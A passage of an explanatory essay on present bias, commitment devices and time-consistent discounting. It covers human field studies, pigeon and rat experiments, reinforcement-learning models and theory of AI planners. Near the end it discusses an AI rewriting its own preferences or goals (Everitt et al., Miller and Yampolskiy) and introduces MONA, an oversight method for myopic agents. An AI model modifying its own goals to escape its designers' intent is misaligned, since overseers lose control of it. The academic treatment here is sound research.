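| 0.7 (sophisticated) | 24 dollars | Waits | 110 dollars |

The partly naive person does worse than the naive one, even though she knows more about herself. She knows enough to buy a commitment device, but she chooses one that is too weak to work. Under a stricter contract, she would have waited and received the 110.

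For *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John worked with a bank in the Philippines that let customers choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. On average, the accounts greatly increased people's savings at the bank, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money. Judged only by average savings, the accounts were a success, yet most clients seem to have chosen a contract that harmed them.

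John suggests that the penalties may have been too low to overcome the clients' self-control problems. The 55 percent default rate doesn't prove this, because clients can also default after losing income or falling ill. People's choices are better evidence. By her measures, those who were more sophisticated about their present bias were less likely to open an account. They also tended to choose higher penalties and were less likely to default. That is what one would expect if full awareness makes people careful about signing up and partial awareness leads them to choose penalties that are too small.

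Carrera and colleagues estimate that the gym members were also partly naive, with an average true β of 0.55 and an average believed β of 0.84. Without any reward, the members forecast 11.5 visits over four weeks and made 7.2. Contracts to go at least 12 times increased attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who wanted them, but 35 percent of the people who took a contract missed the threshold. The economists estimate that those who chose a contract ended up worse off by 8 to 19 dollars on average, depending on the threshold, even after counting the benefits of exercise.

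### Too tempted, or too optimistic?

The forecast of 11.5 visits could also have been too high because some gym members expected more free time than they got. If so, that optimism explains part of the gap between their forecasts and their actual visits, and their true β was closer to 1 than the estimated 0.55.

The Berkeley students' commitment choices were evidence against optimism as the full explanation in that study. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tested the optimism explanation more directly by showing people their own record. In the morning, participants divided tasks between later that day and two days later. They could change the division that evening unless they had committed to it, and they could offer to do extra tasks in exchange for that commitment. A week later, they faced the same choices again. Before this second round, some learned how much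 work they had put off in the first and how badly they had predicted their bedtimes.

Optimism and present bias predict different responses to this information. An optimist learns that her days are busier than she thought, so she should plan more realistically and put off less work. She has no particular reason to buy commitment. A naive person with present bias already knows how busy she is, so she should not change how she divides the work. But she learns that she gives in more than she expected, which can make her want commitment.

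Among people who had put off work in the first week, the information reduced how much they put off in the second and increased their demand for commitment. The economists compared each informed person who had changed her plan with a similar person who had received no information. They classified 39 percent of these informed people as mistaken about their time, 25 percent as present-biased and 21 percent as both. The other 15 percent fit neither explanation. These percentages are rough, since ordinary variation from one week to the next would put some people in each group. The average effects of the information are better evidence that present bias is not the only cause.

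Information about themselves made these participants want more commitment, while similar information made the gym members want less. This may be because the gym members' commitment was riskier. They stood to lose 80 dollars if anything kept them away in the next four weeks, whereas the other participants' commitment only held them to a division of small tasks later the same day.

Optimism also changes which remedy makes sense. A record of how an optimist's earlier plans turned out can help correct her mistaken view of next week. A fine doesn't correct that view, and if she accepts one because she is sure she will avoid it, she may well have to pay.

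### How much can a remedy ask people to know?

If β is 0.55 and people believe it is 0.84, they expect a present bias of 0.16 when it is actually 0.45, so they foresee about a third of it. By the same calculation, the information about past visits raised the gym members' awareness of their bias from 30 to 49 percent. These figures come from one group of gym members and depend on the model, but they fit the rest of the evidence reasonably well. Many people know that they will fall short of their plans, but far fewer know by how much.

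That degree of awareness can be enough for remedies that people only have to accept, especially if they can try them and drop them. The Mysore workers could change their targets daily and had months to learn what suited them. People need much more awareness to choose the size of their own penalty, and a bank that offers such contracts should expect many clients to set the penalty too low.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that paying every member a fixed amount per visit would do more good than the commitment contracts they studied, for the same average increase in attendance. A member could benefit without predicting her own behavior or even thinking she had a problem. Somebody else would have to set the payment, which the economists put at $7.54 per visit.

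## Pigeons that removed a temptation, and a learning model that does the same

The Mysore workers and the gym members could think about their own future behavior, so their choices can't show whether commitment requires such thinking. Pigeons are a better test. If a pigeon learns to peck a key whose only effect is to remove a tempting reward, then either pigeons foresee their own lapses or commitment requires less foresight than the economists' sophisticated agent has.

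### A key that only took something away

Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, gave pigeons a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key and a larger amount after a delay if they left it alone. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a key of a different color earlier in the trial. Pecking this early key kept the tempting option from appearing, so the bird had to wait for the larger reward. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked the early key.

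The pigeons did not peck the early colored key when it no longer prevented the tempting option. This suggests that they had not been pecking it simply because food tended to follow.

Rachlin and Green had published a similar experiment in 1972. Their pigeons first chose between two paths with the same waiting time. The first path led to a choice between a small immediate reward and a large delayed one, and the second led only to the large delayed reward. The birds chose the first path and then took the small reward when the wait was short, but they chose the second path, which removed the temptation, when the wait was long.

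Ainslie acknowledges in his *Annotated Bibliography* that only a minority of the birds, three in ten, learned to commit, but he adds that those three did so robustly. Preference reversals seem to be more common. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) let six pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain and four seconds of access that came four seconds later. With almost no delay before the smaller reward, all six preferred it. When the experimenters added the same delay to both rewards, up to 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger one. When they removed the extra delay, four went back to the smaller reward and two stayed with the larger. So a bird that has the conflict that makes commitment useful won't necessarily learn to commit.

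Pigeons can also choose a commitment that proves too weak. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), birds could choose a path on which the smaller reward was still available but came with a punishment. They occasionally took the smaller reward and were punished, much as many of the Philippine bank clients paid penalties they had chosen themselves.

### Ten seconds earlier

A simple hyperbola shows why a bird might peck both keys. Suppose a reward's value is its amount divided by one plus the delay in seconds, and the bird can have 2 units of food now or 4 units in 3 seconds.

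| When the bird compares them | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the choice | 2/1 = 2 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Ten seconds earlier | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 |

At the moment of choice, the smaller reward is worth twice as much as the larger one. Ten seconds earlier, the larger one is worth more. They are equal two seconds before the choice, when each is worth two-thirds of a unit, so a bird that discounts this way would commit to the larger reward only if it could do so more than two seconds ahead. This fits Rachlin and Green's finding that the birds committed only when the wait before the choice was long.

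A bird that has gone through the trial many times has experienced getting 4 units of food after 13 seconds when it pecks the early key and 2 units after 10 seconds when it doesn't. If the two outcomes strengthen the early peck in proportion to 0.29 and 0.18, the bird can learn to commit as it would learn anything else that brings food, without having to imagine itself giving in.

### Why most learning models fail

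This explanation assumes that an animal can learn values that follow a hyperbola, but a model that learns such values is hard to build. In the usual method, temporal-difference learning, the learner keeps an estimated value for each situation. After each step, it corrects its estimate for the situation it just left toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the situation it is now in. As the learner repeats the experience, information about a distant reward moves back one step at a time, so the learner never has to look far ahead.

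An ordinary learner of this kind discounts exponentially, so its preference between the two rewards never reverses and it gains nothing from the early key. If γ is below about 0.79 per second, 2 is more than 4γ³, and the learner prefers the smaller reward both at the choice and ten seconds earlier. If γ is higher, it waits for the larger reward anyway.

*A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2010) tested four models that biologists and computer scientists had proposed for learning with hyperbolic discounting. Each simulated agent could enter a situation that offered both a smaller and a larger reward, or one that offered only the larger. Under three of the models, agents never committed to the larger reward. When they preferred the smaller reward in the situation that offered both, they also preferred to keep that choice open.

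One of the three applies a hyperbola to each stretch of waiting, but starts a new one whenever the situation changes. At the choice, it assigns the two rewards values of 2 and 1, as before. For ten seconds earlier, it divides both values by 11 and gets 0.18 and 0.09. The correct hyperbola gives 0.18 and 0.29, because it treats the wait for the larger reward as a single 13-second delay, and the first few seconds of a delay reduce its value the most.

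The other two models use the average reward to set how fast value falls. They produce a hyperbola when a single path leads to a single reward, but not when there is a choice between paths.

All three models fail for the same reason. The value of having the choice lies between the values of the two rewards, because the agent sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. If the agent prefers the smaller reward, the choice is worth more to it than the larger reward alone. Each model then discounts both values over the same delay without changing which is higher, so the agent never commits.

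### Many learners with different discount rates

The fourth model comes from Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. It consists of many small learners, called µAgents, which all discount exponentially but at different rates. Each keeps its own estimates, and the agent as a whole acts on their average. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward d steps away is

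∫₀¹ γᵈ dγ = 1/(1 + d)

which is the hyperbola from the pigeon example.

Two learners are enough to show how this leads to commitment. Suppose an agent has one learner with γ = 0.5 per second and another with γ = 0.9 per second, and always takes the option with the higher average value.

| | Impatient learner (γ = 0.5) | Patient learner (γ = 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the choice, smaller reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
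| At the choice, larger reward | 0.5 | 2.92 | 1.71 |
| Ten seconds earlier, smaller reward | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Ten seconds earlier, larger reward | 0.0005 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

The impatient learner prefers the smaller reward at both times, and the patient learner always prefers the larger. But ten seconds ahead, both rewards are almost worthless to the impatient learner, so the patient learner determines the average. An agent that stored only the averages 2 and 1.71 could not reproduce this, because those averages don't show how much each learner contributed.

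The patient learner learns the value of leaving the choice open from what the whole agent actually does. Since the agent keeps taking the smaller reward, the patient learner comes to value the open choice at 2. If its estimate were based on the agent waiting for the larger reward, as the patient learner would on its own, the value would be 2.92 and the early key would offer no advantage. Kurth-Nelson and Redish call the resulting behavior sophisticated, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense. In the simulated town, Beth got the same result by forecasting her own behavior instead of learning from past outcomes.

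In the main simulation, 1,000 learners chose between 10 units of reward after one step and 50 units after 50 steps. The agent picked the smaller reward about five times as often as the larger. When it could commit 100 steps earlier, it did so 2.3 times as often as it kept the choice open.

This result is fragile. With 100 learners instead of 1,000, the agent no longer preferred to commit under the settings tested, even though the average discount curve looked almost the same. Raising the most patient learner's γ from 0.99 to 0.999 restored the preference. That learner has little influence over short delays, but it matters over long ones because the others have discounted the rewards to almost nothing. If animals learn in anything like this way, small differences in how they value the distant future could decide whether they commit, which might partly explain why only three of Ainslie's ten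 birds did. But nobody measured those birds' discount curves precisely enough to check.

The model also predicts that very impatient agents can prefer commitment most strongly, provided they are offered it early enough. An impatient agent gains more from removing the smaller reward because it would otherwise almost always take it, whereas a patient agent often takes the larger one anyway. Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore suggest that clinicians should offer people with addictions a commitment device well before the drug is within reach. They knew of no experiment that had tested the model's prediction.

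### A rival model after a small repair

William Alexander and Joshua Brown built one of the models that failed. In *Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014), they replied that a minor change lets it commit too. In the original model, if a step has value V, the agent values the step before it at VR/(V + R), where R is the average reward on a trial. The change redefines R as the reward still to come.

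The pigeon example shows why this could work. If R is 3 for both paths, the values at the choice, 2 for the smaller reward and 1 for the larger, become 1.2 and 0.75 one second earlier and 0.86 and 0.6 a second before that. The smaller reward stays ahead however early the values are compared. If R is instead 2 on the path to the smaller reward and 4 on the path to the larger, the values at zero, one, two and three seconds before the choice are 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 for the smaller reward and 1, 0.8, 0.67 and 0.57 for the larger. The two are equal at two seconds and the larger is ahead at three, as the hyperbola requires.

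The evidence for the repair consists of unpublished simulations by Zarr and colleagues, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If they are right, a learner capable of commitment must remember more than a single value for each situation, so that two values can fade at different speeds, but it doesn't need many discount rates.

Zarr and colleagues then compared the two approaches using series of rewards. Their own model implies that rewards close together raise each other's value, while the many-learner model discounts each reward separately and adds up the results. They asked 25 people, mostly students, to choose between an imaginary sum now and, for example, 1,000 dollars after 6, 18 and 30 months. Separate discounting fit the answers better, which favors the many-learner model. Plain exponential discounting was the best fit for seven of the 25, more than any other single model. But the participants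 had no chance to commit, so the result is little help in explaining how commitment comes about.

### One system or several

The conflict in the many-learner model is between parts that work in the same way and differ only in their discount rates, whereas people often describe temptation as a struggle between reason and impulse. A later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012), sets out both possibilities.

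On the first account, preference reversals arise within a single system. An animal learns from rewards at several discount rates at once, and which rates matter most depends on how far away the rewards are. The animal repeats the early action because that action has led to reward, so it can commit without consciously anticipating a lapse.

The second account divides decision-making among several systems. A deliberative system works out where each action will lead, a habitual system repeats what has worked before, and a Pavlovian system produces inborn reactions such as approaching food. Suppose the deliberative system always prefers the larger reward, but the Pavlovian system adds value to a smaller one that is right in front of the animal. Well before the choice, the Pavlovian system has nothing to react to, so the deliberative system can remove the temptation without interference. On this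 account, it would do so because it foresees the impulsive choice, and that foresight is much closer to what we ordinarily mean by self-knowledge.

Both accounts predict a reversal and allow commitment, so observing a reversal or commitment doesn't settle which account is right. Kurth-Nelson and Redish write that the extent to which commitment depends on insight "is unknown at this time". Their model shows that an agent can learn to commit without insight, but it doesn't show that pigeons or people learn that way.

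Some evidence suggests that self-knowledge plays a part when people remove temptations. *Restricting Temptations*, a brain-imaging study, found that brain activity related to commitment varied with how good people were at self-control. The region involved, at the front of the brain, also seems to have a role in self-awareness. But a brain region can have several functions, and the researchers left it to future work to test whether people were learning about their own self-control.

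### Committing to what one already wants

Even people can remove a temptation without expecting their willpower to fail. The choices participants made in *Conquering the inner couch potato* suggest that they did so to increase their motivation. An easy alternative can make a harder goal less attractive, so removing the alternative makes the goal easier to choose.

The 59 participants, all men, chose between pictures of women that they had earlier rated as less or more enjoyable. The less enjoyable pictures required no effort or waiting. To see a more enjoyable one, participants had to squeeze a hand grip hard two, four or six times in one task, and wait 4 to 10 seconds in the other. They could give up at any point and take the less enjoyable picture. On half of the trials they could remove that option beforehand, and they did so 52 percent of the time in the effort task and 49 percent in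 the waiting task.

People had little reason to fear giving up, since when they could not commit, they abandoned the better reward in only 0.5 percent of effort trials and 1.7 percent of waiting trials. But being able to commit raised the share of trials on which they got the better reward from 79 to 83 percent in the effort task and from 71 to 77 percent in the waiting task. Most of this gain must have come from people choosing the better reward more often at the start.

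People committed more often when they more clearly preferred the better picture to the free one, as the motivation account predicts. If they had been guarding against weak willpower, they should have committed most when the free picture was most tempting relative to the better one.

This is good evidence that fear of a lapse wasn't why participants committed in these tasks, but it doesn't apply as easily to the pigeons. The participants committed just before they chose, which left little time for their preferences to reverse. Committing also carried no penalty, so someone who already wanted the better picture lost nothing by removing the other.

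### Deciding several times at once

An agent with a present bias can also become more patient by bundling, which means making one decision that covers a series of choices. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested this on eight rats. One lever gave a smaller amount of sugar water immediately, and the other gave 150 microliters after three seconds. In some sessions each press determined one reward, and in others it determined the next three, which came in six-second cycles. The rats chose the larger, later reward more often when each press determined three rewards.

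The hyperbola again shows why. When the immediate reward is 50 microliters and each press counts once, it is worth 50, while the later reward is worth 150/4 = 37.5. With three rewards per press, the totals are

50 × (1 + 1/7 + 1/13) ≈ 61.0 for the immediate rewards

150 × (1/4 + 1/10 + 1/16) ≈ 61.9 for the later ones

The second and third rewards are far enough away that their size matters more than the three-second wait, and together they just outweigh the temptation of the first. For an exponential agent, bundling would multiply the values of both single rewards by the same factor, so it would never change the agent's choice.

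The same thing happens with the person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, who takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. Suppose she faces this choice once a month for five months, starting today, and has to make all five decisions now. Always taking the 100 is worth 100 + 4 × 70 = 380 to her, while always waiting is worth 5 × 77 = 385, so she waits.

The experimenters imposed the bundling on the rats by programming the lever that way. People can try to bundle their own choices by adopting a personal rule. A smoker may say yes when she asks herself whether she wants this cigarette, but no when she asks whether she wants to be someone who smokes. Ainslie describes such rules as private side bets. The smoker stakes the value of all her later successes against the one cigarette, because giving in today would make her less confident that she will hold out tomorrow.

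A personal rule requires more self-knowledge than pressing a lever that delivers three rewards, because nothing outside the smoker ties tomorrow's cigarette to today's. The rule works only if she treats today's choice as evidence of what she will do later, and she can always decide that today is an exception. Ainslie concedes that this process is hard to study in controlled experiments, because each choice depends on a prediction that the choice changes. The rat experiments show that bundling makes an animal more patient, but they don't show that a person can bundle her choices merely by deciding to.

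### What repetition can replace

Removing a temptation as the pigeons did requires an agent's early preference between the rewards to conflict with its preference at the time of choice. Without that conflict, the early key has no advantage. The agent doesn't have to foresee the conflict if it can learn from repeated experience, but that works only where the same situation keeps recurring. Ainslie's pigeons met the two keys many times, and the Mysore workers had months to find out whether targets suited them. People deciding how much to save for retirement can't learn this way, because they usually retire only once.

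A one-step agent has neither the conflict nor a way to learn from such repetition. In temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate for an action by

α × (reward now + γ × value of the next situation − current estimate)

where α is the learning rate. Pecking the early key brings no food at that moment, so the reward is zero. With γ = 0, the value of the next situation drops out as well. If the estimate starts at zero, it stays there, whether the key leads to 4 units of food or 2. The agent may peck the key by chance and get the larger reward 13 seconds later, but it will never credit the reward to the peck, however many times this happens.

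## A planner whose horizon moves as it acts

A planner that always looks the same number of steps ahead can drop its plan at every step, even if it has learned nothing new. This doesn't happen if the hard horizon is a fixed date, which leaves the planner short-sighted but consistent. The one-step agent is also consistent, because it never has a reason to form a plan that pecking the early key would break.

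### When later weights match earlier ones

Strotz assumed that the discount on a reward depends only on how far off it is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let an agent use a different set of weights at each step. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives, when it is at step k, to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

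d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onward

In words, the agent's later weights must be its first weights multiplied by one common number.

The first half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. The second half is that if the ratio between two weights changes over time, the agent would make some choice differently at the two times. For the person with β = 0.7, the ratio between the weights on days 30 and 31 changes when day 30 arrives, so her preference reverses if the sum offered on day 31 is between 100 dollars and 100/0.7, or about 143 dollars.

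Exponential discounting meets the condition because each passing step multiplies all the remaining weights by 1/γ. A fixed end date also meets it. An agent that counts every reward up to step 10 in full and nothing after that has the same weights at step 4 as at step 1, so the common number is 1.

A moving horizon fails. These are the weights of a planner that counts the current step and the next one:

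| | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Reward at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights at step 2 | (past) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Between the two rows, the weight on step 3 rises from 0 to 1, and no multiplication can turn 0 into 1.

Strotz's result follows as a special case in which weights depend only on delay. At step 1, the rewards at steps 2 and 3 are one and two steps away. At step 2, they are zero steps and one step away. The ratio of their weights stays the same only if each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, which is exponential discounting.

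An agent can also become more patient while staying time-consistent. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes power discounting, which gives each time step t a fixed weight, such as 1/t². At step 10, a reward ten steps later counts for a quarter as much as an immediate one. At step 100, it counts for 83 percent as much. The agent looks further ahead as it ages, but it keeps its plans because the weight on each step stays the same. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in simulated agents and reproduced several of the theoretical results.

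Changing γ while an agent is running can make its choices inconsistent over time, even though they would be consistent under any fixed γ. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents. With γ = 0.95, an agent plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but if someone has lowered γ to 0.9 by day 30, it takes the 100.

### A prize that grows while the planner waits

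Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an agent with a moving horizon can plan. In their example, the agent can claim a prize once. The prize is worth t/(t + 1) at step t, so it grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Waiting carries no penalty, and the agent can earn no other reward.

At step 1, the planner that counts two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to claim the prize at the next step but never does, so it gets nothing.

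A planner that looks 1,000 steps ahead intends to claim the prize at the last step it can see, but that step is always 999 steps away, so it never claims the prize. The one-step agent claims 1/2 immediately, because waiting brings no reward at the current step, and so in this environment it does better than a planner with any longer moving horizon.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values its options at step 1 as follows:

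| Step at which it claims | Prize | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.547 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to claim the prize at step 3. When it reaches step 3, taking 3/4 now is still better than waiting one more step for 4/5, which is worth only 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72 after discounting, so it takes the 3/4. A more patient agent with γ = 0.999 would wait until step 31 and get 31/32.

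A fixed-episode agent whose episode ends with step 10 plans to claim 10/11 at that step and follows its plan. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a fixed end date also has a drawback: someone has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

The prize is an extreme case, and the planner's failure is partly due to the environment. Even an agent that didn't discount and had no end date would have no best step at which to collect, because the next step would always be better. But the moving-horizon planner does have a best plan at every step, and it abandons each one. Its waiting does harm only when nothing forces it to stop. If the prize expired after step 20, the same planner would wait until then and collect 20/21, the most any agent could get.

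The planner's mistake is also closer to that of a naive person who plans every day to do a chore tomorrow than to that of the person choosing between 100 and 110 dollars, who takes the money too early.

### A planner that foresees its own delays

The planner might be able to predict that it will keep waiting. To handle this case, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's selves at different steps as players in a game, and look for a plan that no player would want to depart from on its turn, given what the later players will do. Game theorists call such a plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

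In the prize example, a planner that expects to claim at the next step should wait, because the next prize is larger and within its horizon. If it expects to wait at the next step, it should claim now, because any later prize is beyond its horizon. Claiming and waiting must therefore alternate, which leaves two equilibria. In one, the planner would claim at odd steps, so it takes 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it would claim at even steps, so it waits once and takes 2/3 at step 2.

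Both are better than getting nothing. The planner at step 1 moves first and prefers the 2/3, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest it should wait. But they regard the general problem of choosing between equilibria as unsolved, and see it as another reason to build agents with time-consistent weights.

A naive planner can also become sophisticated by observing its own behavior. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study agents that repeatedly face the same problem of when to stop. After each round, the agent sees what it did at every point. In the next round, it expects to act the same way later and chooses its best current action on that basis. They prove that in a problem with T periods, the agent behaves like a sophisticated one after at most T − 1 rounds. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) uses the same kind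 of repeated correction to find the sophisticated solution in continuous time.

Suppose the prize expires after step 4, and the planner counts two steps as before. Hu and Zhou's procedure gives:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | Wait | Wait | Wait | Claim |
| After one round | Claim | Claim | Wait | Claim |
| After two rounds | Wait | Claim | Wait | Claim |

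The naive planner gets 4/5. After one round of observation it expects to wait at step 2, so it settles for 1/2 at step 1. After two rounds it is fully sophisticated and gets 2/3. Judged by the planner's weights at step 1, 2/3 is better than the naive planner's 4/5, because a prize at step 4 counts for nothing. But a user who wanted the largest prize would prefer the naive planner. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise found that foreseeing their own behavior doesn't always leave people better off.

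### The one-step agent is a borderline case

A one-step agent also has a moving horizon, since it always looks exactly one step ahead. At step 1, it gives step 1 a weight of 1 and step 2 a weight of 0. At step 2, it gives step 2 a weight of 1. Again, multiplying 0 by a constant can't produce 1, so the theorem's condition fails and the agent is, strictly speaking, not time-consistent.

The one-step agent doesn't have the same problem as the planner that never claims the prize. Lattimore and Hutter define time consistency as having the same set of best plans at every step. At step 1, the one-step agent is indifferent to what it does at step 2, so every action at step 2 belongs to some best plan. At step 2, only the actions with the highest immediate reward are best. The set of best plans shrinks, which makes the agent time-inconsistent by this definition, but the agent never strictly preferred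 one action at step 2 and then switched to another.

This is an inference from the theorem, since Lattimore and Hutter define exponential discounting only for γ strictly between 0 and 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) is no clearer about γ = 0. It includes γ = 0 among the consistent discount functions, but its definition of consistency requires a strict preference between immediate rewards to remain strict when both rewards are moved into the future. With γ = 0, that preference becomes indifference.

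An agent with γ = 0.001 raises no such difficulty. It meets the condition, and its very faint preference at step 1 about step 2 agrees with what it will want at step 2. As γ falls to 0, this preference fades into indifference and never reverses. The one-step agent therefore belongs with the consistent agents for the purpose of choosing remedies. At step 1 it wouldn't give up any reward to control what it does at step 2.

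### Self-knowledge makes no difference to a consistent agent

Besides naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate consider a resolute agent, which follows the plan that was best at the start even if its preferences change.

Their example is a gym membership that costs 1 unit of reward. Exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. The agent can go home instead of buying or exercising. It discounts hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away, so at the start the whole plan is worth

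−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the agent has paid for the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, while the naive agent buys it and goes home. The sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, with γ between 0 and 1, all three agents behave the same way. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 8.9 at the start, and exercising is worth 11 after the purchase, so each agent buys and exercises. With γ = 0.5, the plan is worth −1.5 and none of them buys. The naive agent assumes that it will follow its plan, and under exponential discounting it does, so making it sophisticated would not change its forecast.

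The result assumes that the agent always finds the best action. An exponential agent that often makes mistakes could still benefit from knowing about them, but it would be correcting for poor calculation instead of for preferences that change.

People usually need a commitment device to be resolute. A programmer can make an agent resolute by having it keep using the discount weights it started with. The agent then has to keep track of time, and Skalse and Abate show that in some environments no resolute policy can ignore how many steps have passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) accounts for this when training agents with general discount functions. In its comparison, the time-consistent method learned faster and reached higher returns than an earlier, time-inconsistent one.

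### Rewriting oneself as a commitment

An AI that can edit its own program has a commitment device that people lack. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence might know it will disagree with its future choices, and so try to change its future preferences or restrict its future decisions. They add that time-inconsistent preferences would not necessarily make it irrational.

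Foresight alone may not be enough for an agent like this. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing more, or take 1 and keep a choice for step 2. The choice is between 3 at step 2, and 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent's weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the streams are worth

- 2 × 4 = 8 if it takes the 4
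- 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 if it later takes the 3 at step 2
- 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 if it later waits for the 3 at step 3

By step 2, its weights on steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, and it prefers the 3 at step 2. The naive agent expects 9 but gets 5. The sophisticated agent takes the 4 and gets 8. Only an agent that can commit itself at step 1 gets 9.

According to the theorem, an inconsistent planner could remove the conflict by rewriting itself to keep its current weights permanently. A planner that counts two steps would then give full weight to steps 1 and 2 and none to anything later, making it a fixed-episode agent whose episode ends at step 2. It would claim the prize of 2/3 and be indifferent to everything from step 3 onward. This would remove the inconsistency but worsen the short-sightedness, because the original planner at least took step 50 into account once it reached step 49.

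The person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 would do much better. Her weights today are 1 for today and 0.7 for every later day. If she could lock in these weights, all days from tomorrow onward would count equally, so her present bias would end tomorrow. Self-modification would make her patient because her plans, unlike the planner's, are already patient.

A consistently impatient agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. If the exponential agent with γ = 0.9 changed its γ to 0.95, it would wait for the 110 dollars. But it now prefers the 100 today, so by its own standards the change would be a small loss, and it would refuse even if the change were free.

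*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) examines self-modification more generally. The argument that a rational agent will preserve its goals holds only if the agent foresees how a modification will change its later actions and judges the results by its current goals. An agent that judged the results by its future goals could rewrite those goals so that every outcome received the highest score. An agent that ignored the effect on its later actions would be indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same, so it might do either.

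The argument also assumes perfect decisions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this assumption for agents that discount exponentially. If an agent has the wrong γ but otherwise chooses perfectly, being able to modify itself doesn't increase the most it can lose. If its decisions can fall short of the best by up to ε, its worst-case loss after t steps of possible self-modification is

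ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

where the agent can earn at most 1 per step. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss can reach its maximum by step 67. With γ = 0.5, it can do so by step 9. An impatient agent is at greater risk because harm in the distant future costs it almost nothing now, so even a small error can let a very harmful modification through. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this quickly.

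Impatience therefore gives an agent no reason to modify itself, but it weakens the reason not to. In the limiting case, a one-step agent is indifferent to any modification that leaves its current reward unchanged, whatever the effect on later steps.

### Where moving horizons are used

Lattimore and Hutter report that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few games reward endless waiting as the prize does. Engineers also use moving horizons in model-predictive control. A vehicle controller, for example, might plan the next few seconds of movement, carry out the first action and plan again using new measurements. Many of its changes of plan respond to new information, and a time-consistent agent would make those changes too.

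The usual fix is to add an estimate, at the horizon, of the value of everything beyond it. A chess program does this when it scores the positions where its search stops. If the estimate is accurate and the agent discounts exponentially, the agent's choices reflect the whole future, and the horizon only limits how much it has to work out in detail.

In the gym membership example, a planner with a two-step horizon and no discounting counts the fee of 1 and the effort of 16 but not the benefit of 30, which comes at the third step, so it goes home. If it adds an estimate of 30 at its horizon, the plan is worth 13, and it buys the membership and exercises. The prize example also needs discounting, because without it, an estimate of the prize's later value only makes waiting more attractive.

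If future rewards are discounted enough, a designer can also leave out the estimate and use a longer horizon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a long enough horizon makes the loss from plans changing as the horizon moves, judged by the agent's weights at step 1, as small as the designer likes. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can collect a total discounted reward of at most 10. By their bound, it loses at most about 2.1 with a horizon of 10 steps and about 0.05 with a horizon of 50.

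But a more distant horizon takes more computation, and an estimate has to be right about a future the planner hasn't examined. If the estimate leaves out the benefit of exercising, the planner still goes home.

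## An AI trained one step at a time, with foresight supplied by an overseer

A planner with a short horizon can use someone else's estimate of what lies beyond it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which shortens the horizon to one step and has an overseer supply the estimate. The overseer can be a person or another AI system.

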